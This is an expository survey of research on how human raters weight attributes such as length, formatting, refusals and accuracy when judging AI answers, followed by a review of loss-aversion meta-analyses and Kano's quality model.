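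Without any adjustment, the preference for length looks much stronger. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But the assistants that wrote longer answers also tended to have higher ratings, and the regression attributes much of their success to the assistants themselves. It is unclear whether that is right. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. By the second round its median was 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model had narrowed from 207 rating points to 35, even after adjusting for style. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model. Voters may therefore have disliked the very short answers because they left things out, but the agents changed more than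 length when they retrained their assistants.

### Attributes that nobody listed in advance

All these studies started from a list of attributes, so they could only find weights for what was on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the attributes emerge from the data:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
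2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. Because so few are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can name.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
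4. They regress raters' choices on each feature, holding the difference in word count constant.

The first three steps do not use the raters' choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the answers in a dataset differ. If no pair of answers differs on an attribute, the votes cannot show what raters think of it. The last step identifies expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer raters chose.

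The source of a dataset's answers strongly affects what the dataset can measure. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values. Those answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

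Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the larger effects, in percentage points of predicted win rate.

| Dataset | Raised an answer's chance of winning | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); mentioning sustainability (−34) |
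| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14); uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Reddit (upvotes on people's comments) | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing (+9) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
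| Tulu 3 training mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A minimal reply (−34) |

These numbers are not part-worths, because each comes from a regression with only one feature and length, so overlapping features are credited with some of the same effect. A refusal on Chatbot Arena is often also cautious, so adding −31 to −21 would count the same dislike twice. The feature descriptions are also imprecise. On Reddit, "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raised the win rate by 29 points, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowered it by 10. Movva and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the answers themselves.

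The Community Alignment raters who rejected answers about sustainability probably did so because the answers were irrelevant. In one example, a user who asks for stylish formal outfits gets advice about renting clothes to reduce waste. In another, a user who wants to build a website gets advice about renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

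The features also miss part of what drives choices. Their predictions scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, whereas Sharma and colleagues' 24 attributes nearly matched a reward model on part of the same dataset. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues included judgments of quality, such as "better written" and "more relevant". Such labels predict choices well because they already contain some of the preference the regression is supposed to explain.

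### Weights that recur and weights that change sign

Raters in most of these datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. They also tended to favour longer answers, in line with Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM. In Scale AI's data, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

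Preferences about tone are much less consistent across datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model check the same features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment.

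The most important reversal is over refusals. Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred answers that refused harmful requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters usually chose the answer that complied, even when it was toxic. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions and presumably want them answered, while crowdworkers are doing a job with instructions. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so we can't tell which difference is responsible by comparing them.

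Developers often combine such datasets for training, and opposite weights may then partly cancel out. To test how the anti-refusal votes affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues trained one on Chatbot Arena data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, still less than half, and its scores on other skills, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. Because this experiment changed the data directly, it gives stronger evidence than the regressions do that these votes shape what a reward model learns.

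Raters within one dataset can also disagree about whether an attribute counts for or against a response. In Community Alignment, the coefficient for prose over lists averaged −0.37 across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred prose, although it was the least popular feature in the dataset.

The reasons for people's choices also vary with the subject of the question. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer reasons for 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which the researchers grouped into categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data covered more than 89% of the reasons. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Humour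 and engagement were rarely reasons for choices on computer science questions, but were more common in the arts and humanities.

These percentages show how often an attribute was given as the reason for a choice, not how much weight it carried. An attribute can decide many choices by a small margin, or matter a great deal in the few pairs where it differs. The reasons are also GPT-4o's guesses. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain the choices, and they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they were explaining other people's choices rather than their own.

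The weight raters give to accuracy is among the hardest to estimate from any of this data. Style control has no term for accuracy, so a model's accuracy becomes part of its overall strength. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, where accuracy is easiest to check. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge what was true. A low weight on accuracy also need not mean that raters are indifferent to it, because they can miss errors. This applies even to the finding in *Style Over Substance* (2025) that evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

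## Do raters know their own weights, and does the form of the question change them?

All the weights so far came from regressions on raters' choices. Psychologists have found since at least 1971 that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their decisions. Asking raters what matters to them may therefore be an imperfect substitute for the regressions, although it would be simpler and would avoid the problem of attributes that come in bundles. Chen and colleagues, who review the earlier work, tested whether the mismatch also holds for people who rate AI answers.

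### What people said and what they rewarded

Chen and colleagues used data from PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Each then held about six conversations, writing an opening prompt in each and scoring up to four models' answers to it from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 people.

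To compare the survey with the scores, they needed to measure each attribute in an answer's text. They built seven measures that software calculates without human judgement.

| Attribute in the survey | Average stated importance (0–100) | Text measure | Association with the attribute as participants perceived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 |
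| Fluency | 86.8 | Few defects, such as breaking off mid-sentence | 0.09 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Caution phrases, such as advice to consult a professional | −0.01 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's description of themselves | 0.02 |

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on each attribute. The last column shows how closely the text measure tracked those ratings, with 0 meaning no relationship.

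Chen and colleagues also measured five features that the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They then fitted this regression:

s = α_c + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ_m + π_p + ε

Here, s is the score and the x terms are the twelve features, measured in standard deviations. The constant α_c differs for each conversation, so the regression compares only answers that one person scored for one prompt. The terms μ_m and π_p adjust for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

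An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. Similarity to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and freedom from defects 1.58. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14 points. Caution phrases added 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though participants had rated safety as important.

Length, the feature with the largest weight, was therefore missing from the survey. But half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the length coefficient of 5.56 describes the difference between short answers and very short ones. It may also reflect other merits of longer answers. The coefficient was only 1.84 later in each conversation, when participants scored pairs of answers from the same model, which tend to be more alike.

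These are averages over all participants. If raters know their own weights, people who call an attribute important should also reward it more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person's priorities:

weight of attribute k for person i = β_k + γ_k S_ik

S_ik is how far person i's importance rating for attribute k was above their own average rating, in standard deviations. Measuring from each person's own average removes the difference between people who call everything important and people who don't. A positive γ means that stated priorities and scores agree. Across the seven text measures, γ averaged 0.09 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25, p = 0.30), so stated priorities did not detectably predict the weights.

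The researchers then replaced the text measures with profiles of the 21 models. A model's factuality profile, for example, was how factual other participants found its answers on average. This time γ averaged 0.93 (p < 0.001). People who prioritized an attribute tended to give higher scores to models that others perceived as strong on it, although they never saw the profiles.

### Why the two results are compatible

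The text measure of factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so in the Berlin Wall question, answer B gets the same value whether it dates the start of construction to 1961 or 1962. A rater who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer answers that score higher on this measure, so we would expect a γ near zero even if the rater knew their own weights perfectly.

Most of the other text measures have the same problem, as five of the seven had almost no relationship with the attribute as participants perceived it. Someone who values safety may see no use in a warning on a harmless answer, so the 0.05 for caution phrases is poor evidence that raters were indifferent to safety. The favourite answers also scored 85 out of 100 on perceived safety, higher than on any other attribute, so the answers may rarely have differed much in safety.

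A model's profile is closer to what the survey asked about, because it consists of people's judgements of factuality, helpfulness and so on. It also averages over many people and answers, which removes a lot of noise.

Models that seem factual also tend to seem helpful and fluent, and the average correlation between profiles was 0.92, so the profiles might measure only general quality. Chen and colleagues checked this in two ways. γ was smaller but still clearly positive, at 0.29, after they removed each model's general quality, and it averaged −0.06 when they matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The priorities therefore seem to be about specific attributes, though their effect is small on a scale where one person's scores in a conversation typically spanned 52 points. The comparison of measures was also exploratory, because the researchers added it after writing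 their analysis plan.

Raters may still not know what leads them to give a high score. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual. A rater can sincerely put factuality first but take length as a sign of it, and so reward length without noticing.

### Reasons and requests

Participants also rated how important each attribute had been in choosing their favourite answer. These importance ratings were much more strongly associated with how well they thought the answer had done on that attribute (standardised association 0.55) than with the matching text measure (0.03) or length (0.045). But participants gave both ratings together after the conversation, and the wording was nearly the same, so some of the agreement could come from participants justifying a choice they had already made.

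Comments in participants' own words were more informative about length. In these comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked at least once for shorter ones. Participants gave length 0.78 points less weight for each standard deviation by which the balance of requests in their other conversations shifted toward shorter answers. The relationship also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length.

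The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found. A direct question about length might therefore work better, but nobody asked these participants one.

### How much raters differ

Chen and colleagues used a random-coefficient model and found that people differ consistently in how much weight they give five of the twelve features, especially length. The average weight of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, in units of each person's typical variation in scores. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

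Identifying those people is much harder. Six conversations from each of 1,396 people are enough to detect that people differ, but six are too few to measure one person's weights. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations where people's weights really did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.

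Personal information also did little to predict choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Letting stated priorities adjust the weights on text features lowered this by 0.23 percentage points, and estimating each person's weights from their other conversations made almost no difference. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, which came from requests about concrete features and, less certainly, from a person's past liking for particular models. A more flexible model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

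Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personal information by building assistants with it. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four versions of the model Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified version
- a version trained on everyone's scores from 2023
- a version trained on the same scores that also learned a separate adjustment for each person
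- a version with a written description of the user, which gave either their demographics alone or also a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations

Participants picked the opening answer from the personally trained version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the unmodified version 22.0%, and the version with a written description 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, pooled training raised scores by 4.33 points over the unmodified version, and personal training raised them by 5.78. So most of the benefit came from what people have in common, as in Chen and colleagues' predictions.

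The version of the assistant that used written descriptions did badly largely because it wrote the shortest answers. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an opening answer's odds of winning by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, this version's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The researchers used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, so a stronger assistant might make better use of a description.

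People's stated preferences seem stable. When participants reread the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, showing people their own words encourages them to agree, and 47% made some edits when they had the chance.

### Scores and rankings

If raters used the same fixed weights for scoring and comparing answers, the answer they preferred in a pair should also get the higher score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7, and annotators also compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The scores and the direct comparisons agreed for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

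This mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because most of it involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners in 14%. Much of the mismatch may also be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that, within the comparisons alone, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one verdict was a tie. Scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time by the same rule.

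Agreement was higher when the same people answered both questions. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators saw two answers, scored each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. After the researchers removed outlying judgements, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Annotators may have wanted their preference to be consistent with the scores they had just given.

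Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can record these differences, which are too small for a five-point scale. Training on both kinds of data also worked better than training on either alone. On the RewardBench benchmark, Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 93.0 when they trained it only on helpfulness scores, 92.7 when they trained it only on comparisons weighted by strength of preference, and 93.7 when they trained it on the scores first and then on the comparisons.

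In PRISM-X, participants both scored and ranked their conversations with the four models. Their highest-scored model was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the other 31.2% of cases, the same person gave two different answers in one sitting about what they liked best.

These studies don't separate the change from scoring answers to ranking them from the change from judging an answer alone to judging it beside others. Bansal and colleagues changed both at once. Wang and colleagues' annotators and the PRISM-X participants could compare answers even when scoring them, which may partly explain why their scores and preferences agreed more closely.

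The second change is likely to matter. A rater who reads answer B alone has to decide from memory whether four sentences of background is a lot, but the extra background is obvious when B appears next to A. A comparison can also expose an error. If another answer dated the start of construction to 1961, the rater would see that the two dates conflict and might check them. The weights on detail and accuracy could therefore both rise even if the rater's priorities stayed the same.

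Bansal and colleagues' examples conflict on which attributes gain weight when annotators compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. In one case, annotators who compared two answers favoured the denser one, while annotators who scored it on its own marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which density helped an answer when annotators scored it and accuracy helped when they compared answers.

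The form of the question can also change which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both given by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers individually, the gains were 4.3 points for training on comparisons and 5.0 for training on scores, so training on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

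### Choosing and rejecting

A question can also ask which option to reject. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that strengths count for more when people choose and weaknesses count for more when they reject, even when there are only two options and rejecting one means keeping the other. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) describes his best-known test. Participants imagined deciding which of two divorced parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also some health problems and a lot of work travel. Some participants said which parent they would award custody to, and others said which parent they would deny custody to.

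The share awarding custody to the second parent and the share denying it added up to 119%. They would have added up to 100% if the two questions were equivalent.

Answer B resembles this parent, since it has both more merits than A and a worse flaw. In the earlier example, its background and tone were worth 1.5 and its error −2.5. If asking raters which answer they would choose makes merits count 1.5 times as much, B scores 2.25 − 2.5 = −0.25, and 44% of raters choose it. If asking which they would reject makes flaws count 1.5 times as much, B scores 1.5 − 3.75 = −2.25, and 90% reject it. The shares add up to 134%, so researchers who asked only one of the questions would misjudge how raters weight flaws against merits.

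Attempts to repeat Shafir's result have had mixed success. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite, and four showed no effect.

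Shafir and Cheek reply that people now interpret the descriptions differently. In 2022, people saw "average working hours" as a clear advantage in a parent, but in the original tests it was neutral. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions of the custody problem with pretested descriptions, and the shares added up to 128% and 119%. This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but both versions are of one problem and come from researchers who were defending the original claim. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of replications, lists the first two attempts as failed and this one as mixed.

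*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) defends a rival explanation. It holds that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so all differences between the options count for more when they choose, and flaws get no special weight when they reject. But accentuation alone should not lead most people to pick the same option under both questions, because magnifying a difference cannot reverse it. In the first of the new versions, 71% picked the parent with more strengths and weaknesses when asked who should get custody, and 57% picked the same parent when asked who should be denied it. Because 57% is a fairly narrow majority for a few hundred people, the result counts against a pure accentuation account without ruling it out.

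None of these experiments involved AI answers. To test whether the effect applies to AI answers, a trainer could show raters the same pairs and randomly assign each rater to pick either the better or the worse answer. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to pool data from the two questions as if they measured the same weights.

### What a trainer can infer from a survey of priorities

Trainers can use a survey like PRISM's to learn which qualities people want to see in an assistant. On average, its participants cared more about factuality than creativity. Their priorities were somewhat related to which models they liked, but too weakly to personalise an assistant. When Chen and colleagues used priorities together with model profiles to predict individual choices, accuracy rose by only 0.02 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

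The survey cannot supply the weights for a reward model. Average importance ratings of 88.7 for factuality and 69.8 for creativity do not mean that factuality is 1.27 times as valuable as creativity, because the statements do not specify how much of either attribute a person would gain or lose. A trade-off rate has to come from people's choices, as in a conjoint study. A survey also cannot measure the importance of attributes it leaves out, such as length in PRISM.

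For features that people can see, such as length and formatting, it is better to ask raters about the feature itself and then check their replies against their later choices. For accuracy and safety, a trainer needs people who can judge whether an answer is correct or a warning is appropriate, because counting the numbers and caution phrases in a response measures neither. If raters call safety important but seem to give it no weight, the trainer should check the measure of safety before concluding that the raters did not mean what they said.

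## Do people in general weight losses more than gains?

Almost all the weights so far are the same for gains and losses. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether people weigh the two equally, mainly by offering them gambles. Most of this work starts from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

### Prospect theory's value function

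If x is an outcome's distance from the reference point, such as the amount of money a person has now, the 1992 version gives its value as:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the curvature. When they are below 1, each additional dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out that these figures came from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical lotteries, although many analyses still treat 2.25 as the typical value.

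Suppose someone can win $20 or lose $15 on the toss of a coin. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) uses this example of a bet that often feels unfavourable, even though it earns $2.50 on average. With λ = 2 and, for simplicity, exponents of 1, its value is:

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 × 15 = −5

Refusing has a value of 0, so this person refuses. They would accept only if the prize were above $30, or above about $33 with exponents of 0.88. In prospect theory, people can also overweight or underweight probabilities, but this doesn't matter here if a 50% chance gets the same weight for a gain as for a loss.

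Researchers can estimate λ only from gambles that mix gains and losses. If every possible outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them equally and can't change which gamble is best.

### How large is λ?

Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for the tendency of estimates from the same article to be alike. In the journal version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), the mean is 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

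The typical person may be less loss-averse than that. Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of participants' individual λs in 85 cases. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few extremely loss-averse people pulled the means up.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got a much lower figure, a mean of 1.31, in a meta-analysis that first appeared in 2018. They fitted the same model to the data from each published experiment on mixed gambles for which they could obtain the raw data, which gave 19 estimates from 17 articles.

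Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for gambles that had gains and losses of equal size and appeared in no particular order. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports this figure.

The three figures lead to different predictions about the bet on winning $20 or losing $15.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | λ | Value of the bet (exponents of 1) |
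|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 1.96 | −4.7 (refuse) |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 19 estimates from 17 articles | 1.31 | +0.2 (barely accept) |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Equal-sized, unordered gambles in Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 | +2.0 (accept) |

### Why the estimates differ

One likely cause is the list of gambles that participants see. Yechiam and Tarabeih, who were testing language models, used six coin tosses that each offered a $6 gain, with losses rising from $2 to $7. A person with no firm opinion might accept the first three and reject the rest. By the formula in that study, this person's λ would be the average of 6/5 and 6/4, or 1.35. If the list continued to a loss of $10 and the person accepted the first four of the nine gambles, λ would be 1.1. Switching near the middle can therefore look like loss aversion when most of the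 bets are favourable. A random order makes the middle harder to find.

Many experiments do use favourable bets. *Revise the Belief in Loss Aversion* notes that brain-imaging studies often offer gains up to twice the size of the losses. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) tested whether this matters by varying the range of gains and losses in four experiments. Depending on the ranges, participants showed loss aversion, weighted gains and losses equally, or responded more strongly to gains.

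One explanation for why people weight losses more than gains is that they judge an amount against the other amounts they have seen. If gains are spread evenly up to $40 and losses up to $20, a $15 loss is larger than three quarters of the losses, but a $15 gain is larger than only three eighths of the gains. Someone who goes by rank will treat the loss as twice as large as the gain. If raters do the same, how much an error appears to count could depend on the other errors in the batch.

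The wording of the question may matter too. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* compares two ways of offering a gamble with equal chances of winning $2,000 and losing $500. When asked whether they would play, 45% of people said yes. When others were asked to choose between the gamble and "$0 with certainty", 78% took the gamble. With exponents of 1, refusing this bet requires a λ above 4, so the first wording makes most people look extremely loss-averse. But the two figures come from studies published in 1992 and 2008, and the participants may have differed as well.

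David Gal and Derek Rucker made a broader criticism in 2018. Much of the early support for loss aversion came from the endowment effect, in which people who own a mug demand more money to give it up than other people would pay to get one. According to Undark, Gal had found this effect in a 2003 mug experiment, so he was disputing the explanation. The criticism, as Collins (2019) summarises it in *The case against loss aversion*, is that inertia could also make owners keep their mugs and buyers keep their money. Collins thinks the evidence from risky bets may be better, but that the effect there depends on the stakes and on what happens if people do nothing.

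When a rater chooses between two unfamiliar answers, the rater doesn't own either one, and neither is the status quo. Inertia is therefore less likely to distort the choice, but mug experiments are also weak evidence of how the rater will choose.

In 2020, Mrkva and colleagues replied to the critics that loss aversion exists but varies with the person and the situation. They found that older consumers were more loss-averse, and argued that status quo bias could not fully explain the effect. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists one replication of their work, by Zeif and Yechiam, as mixed. Zeif and Yechiam got the same result with the original method. But in five further studies, with 2,001 participants, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

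Small stakes may not be the reason. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports significant loss aversion at both small and large stakes, with λ between 1.25 and 1.45.

The disagreement is largely about which designs to trust. If ordered lists and unequal ranges inflate λ, the average of hundreds of studies that use them will be inflated too, even if its interval is narrow. The many study features that Brown and colleagues coded explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Loss aversion over money seems real in many settings, but it is probably weaker than the familiar factor of 2 suggests, and it can disappear when small gains and losses are evenly matched.

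AI judges may have no stable λ either. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered similar coin tosses to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and estimated a λ of 1.09. The estimate was 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, and 1.04 when it included Yechiam and Zeif's abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this mimicry of a human bias, but they had instructed the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have been following that instruction.

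### From gambles to attributes

Rating an answer doesn't involve betting on a coin toss. Of the studies that Brown and colleagues analysed, 83% used money as the reward, which is a poor stand-in for accuracy or detail. Their analysis also excluded studies that compared what people would pay for an item with what they would accept to sell it.

Tversky and Kahneman extended their theory to choices without risk in 1991. In a simple version of that model, each attribute k has its own reference level r_k and its own λ_k. If u_k is the ordinary value of an attribute, its contribution to an option is:

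u_k(x_k) − u_k(r_k) when the option is at or above the reference level

λ_k × [u_k(x_k) − u_k(r_k)] when it is below

The option's total value is the sum of these contributions. A rater could therefore be loss-averse about accuracy but not about tone.

Suppose each step of detail has the invented part-worth of 0.5 and λ for detail is 1.5. Raters choose between an answer with three steps of detail and an otherwise identical answer with one.

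| Detail that the rater expects | Value of three steps | Value of one step | Raters choosing three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | +0.5 | 73% |
| Two steps | +0.5 | −0.75 | 78% |
| Four steps | −0.75 | −2.25 | 82% |

If all the raters expect four steps, their data look the same as data from raters who have no loss aversion and put a weight of 0.75 on detail. A researcher can detect loss aversion only if raters have different expectations, or if some answers have more steps than raters expect and others have fewer.

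In 1993, Hardie, Johnson and Fader studied whether supermarket shoppers buying orange juice weighed losses more than gains. They used the brand a shopper had last bought as the reference point and gave separate weights to gains and losses in price and quality. Being worse than the reference brand on either attribute reduced a brand's appeal more than being better by the same amount increased it. Their model also predicted purchases better than a standard logit model.

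In 2014, Neumann and Böckenholt combined 109 estimates of loss aversion from 33 studies of brand choice. According to Brown and colleagues, the basic model in that analysis gave a λ of 1.49, and a model that accounted for differences between studies gave 1.73. Estimates were lower when researchers used an external reference point, such as the other prices on the shelf, than when they used an internal one, such as a price the shopper remembered. By analogy, raters might show less loss aversion when they compare an answer with the other one in a pair than when they compare it with the assistant they normally use.

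Estimates were also lower in studies that allowed for differences in taste between shoppers. Someone who keeps buying an expensive juice because they like it can seem reluctant to give up quality in a model with the same tastes for everyone. The same mistake could happen with raters, because those who like long answers may use an assistant that writes them, which would make their expectations and tastes hard to tell apart.

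### When a flaw is evidence about everything else

Negativity bias is the broader tendency for bad things to affect people more than good ones. In 2001, Baumeister and colleagues reviewed evidence for it in areas such as relationships, feedback and impressions of other people, and Rozin and Royzman distinguished several forms of it. In one form, negativity dominance, people judge a mixture of good and bad more negatively than the sum of its parts.

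Yechiam (2018) argues that Kahneman and Tversky over-interpreted much of the early evidence for loss aversion. Even if that is right, people's impressions could still show a negativity bias, because that bias doesn't require a reference point or a value function that is steeper for losses.

A rater can give a flaw more weight than a merit simply because the flaw is more informative. Suppose half of all answers come from a careful model that gets 2% of its facts wrong, and half from a careless one that gets 20% wrong. A rater checks one fact. If it is wrong, the chance that the answer came from the careless model rises from 50% to 91%. If it is right, the chance falls only to 45%. The rater has good reason to react much more strongly to an error than to a correct fact, because the error makes the rest of the answer less trustworthy.

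To separate this from loss aversion, a researcher could tell raters that an expert has checked the rest of the answer. Raters could then infer much less about the other sentences from the error, so its extra influence should shrink if it came from that inference. A rater who is loss-averse about accuracy would still weigh the error as heavily as before.

Negativity dominance needs a different test. The flawed, detailed, friendly answer scored −0.7 with the invented part-worths used earlier. If raters consistently treat it as worse than that score implies, the attributes interact. Multiplying the error's penalty by λ would not account for this interaction, because the penalty would still be the same in a plain answer as in a detailed, friendly one.

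### Must-be and attractive qualities

Market researchers have a further reason to doubt that one λ fits every attribute. In the 1980s, the quality-management researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues studied televisions and lamps and concluded that different attributes affect satisfaction in different ways. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical research on Kano's model and customer satisfaction*, list five types:

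| Type of quality | When it is good | When it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Must-be | Adds no satisfaction | Causes dissatisfaction |
| One-dimensional | Adds satisfaction | Causes dissatisfaction |
| Attractive | Adds satisfaction | Causes no dissatisfaction |
| Indifferent | No effect | No effect |
| Reverse | Causes dissatisfaction | Adds satisfaction |

In an answer about the Berlin Wall, a correct date might be a must-be quality, and a well-chosen anecdote might be an attractive one. Having an attractive quality helps more than lacking it hurts, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

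In Kano's questionnaire, customers answer two questions about each attribute: how they would feel if the product had it, and how they would feel if it did not. A table converts each pair of answers into a type, and the attribute is assigned the most common one. This method relies on people predicting their own reactions, so other researchers have tried to infer the types from ratings instead.

Brandt's penalty–reward regression is the best-known method. Customers rate how well a product performs on each attribute and how satisfied they are overall. The researcher sorts the ratings for each attribute into low, middle and high, then fits:

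satisfaction = c + p₁Low₁ + r₁High₁ + p₂Low₂ + r₂High₂ + … + ε

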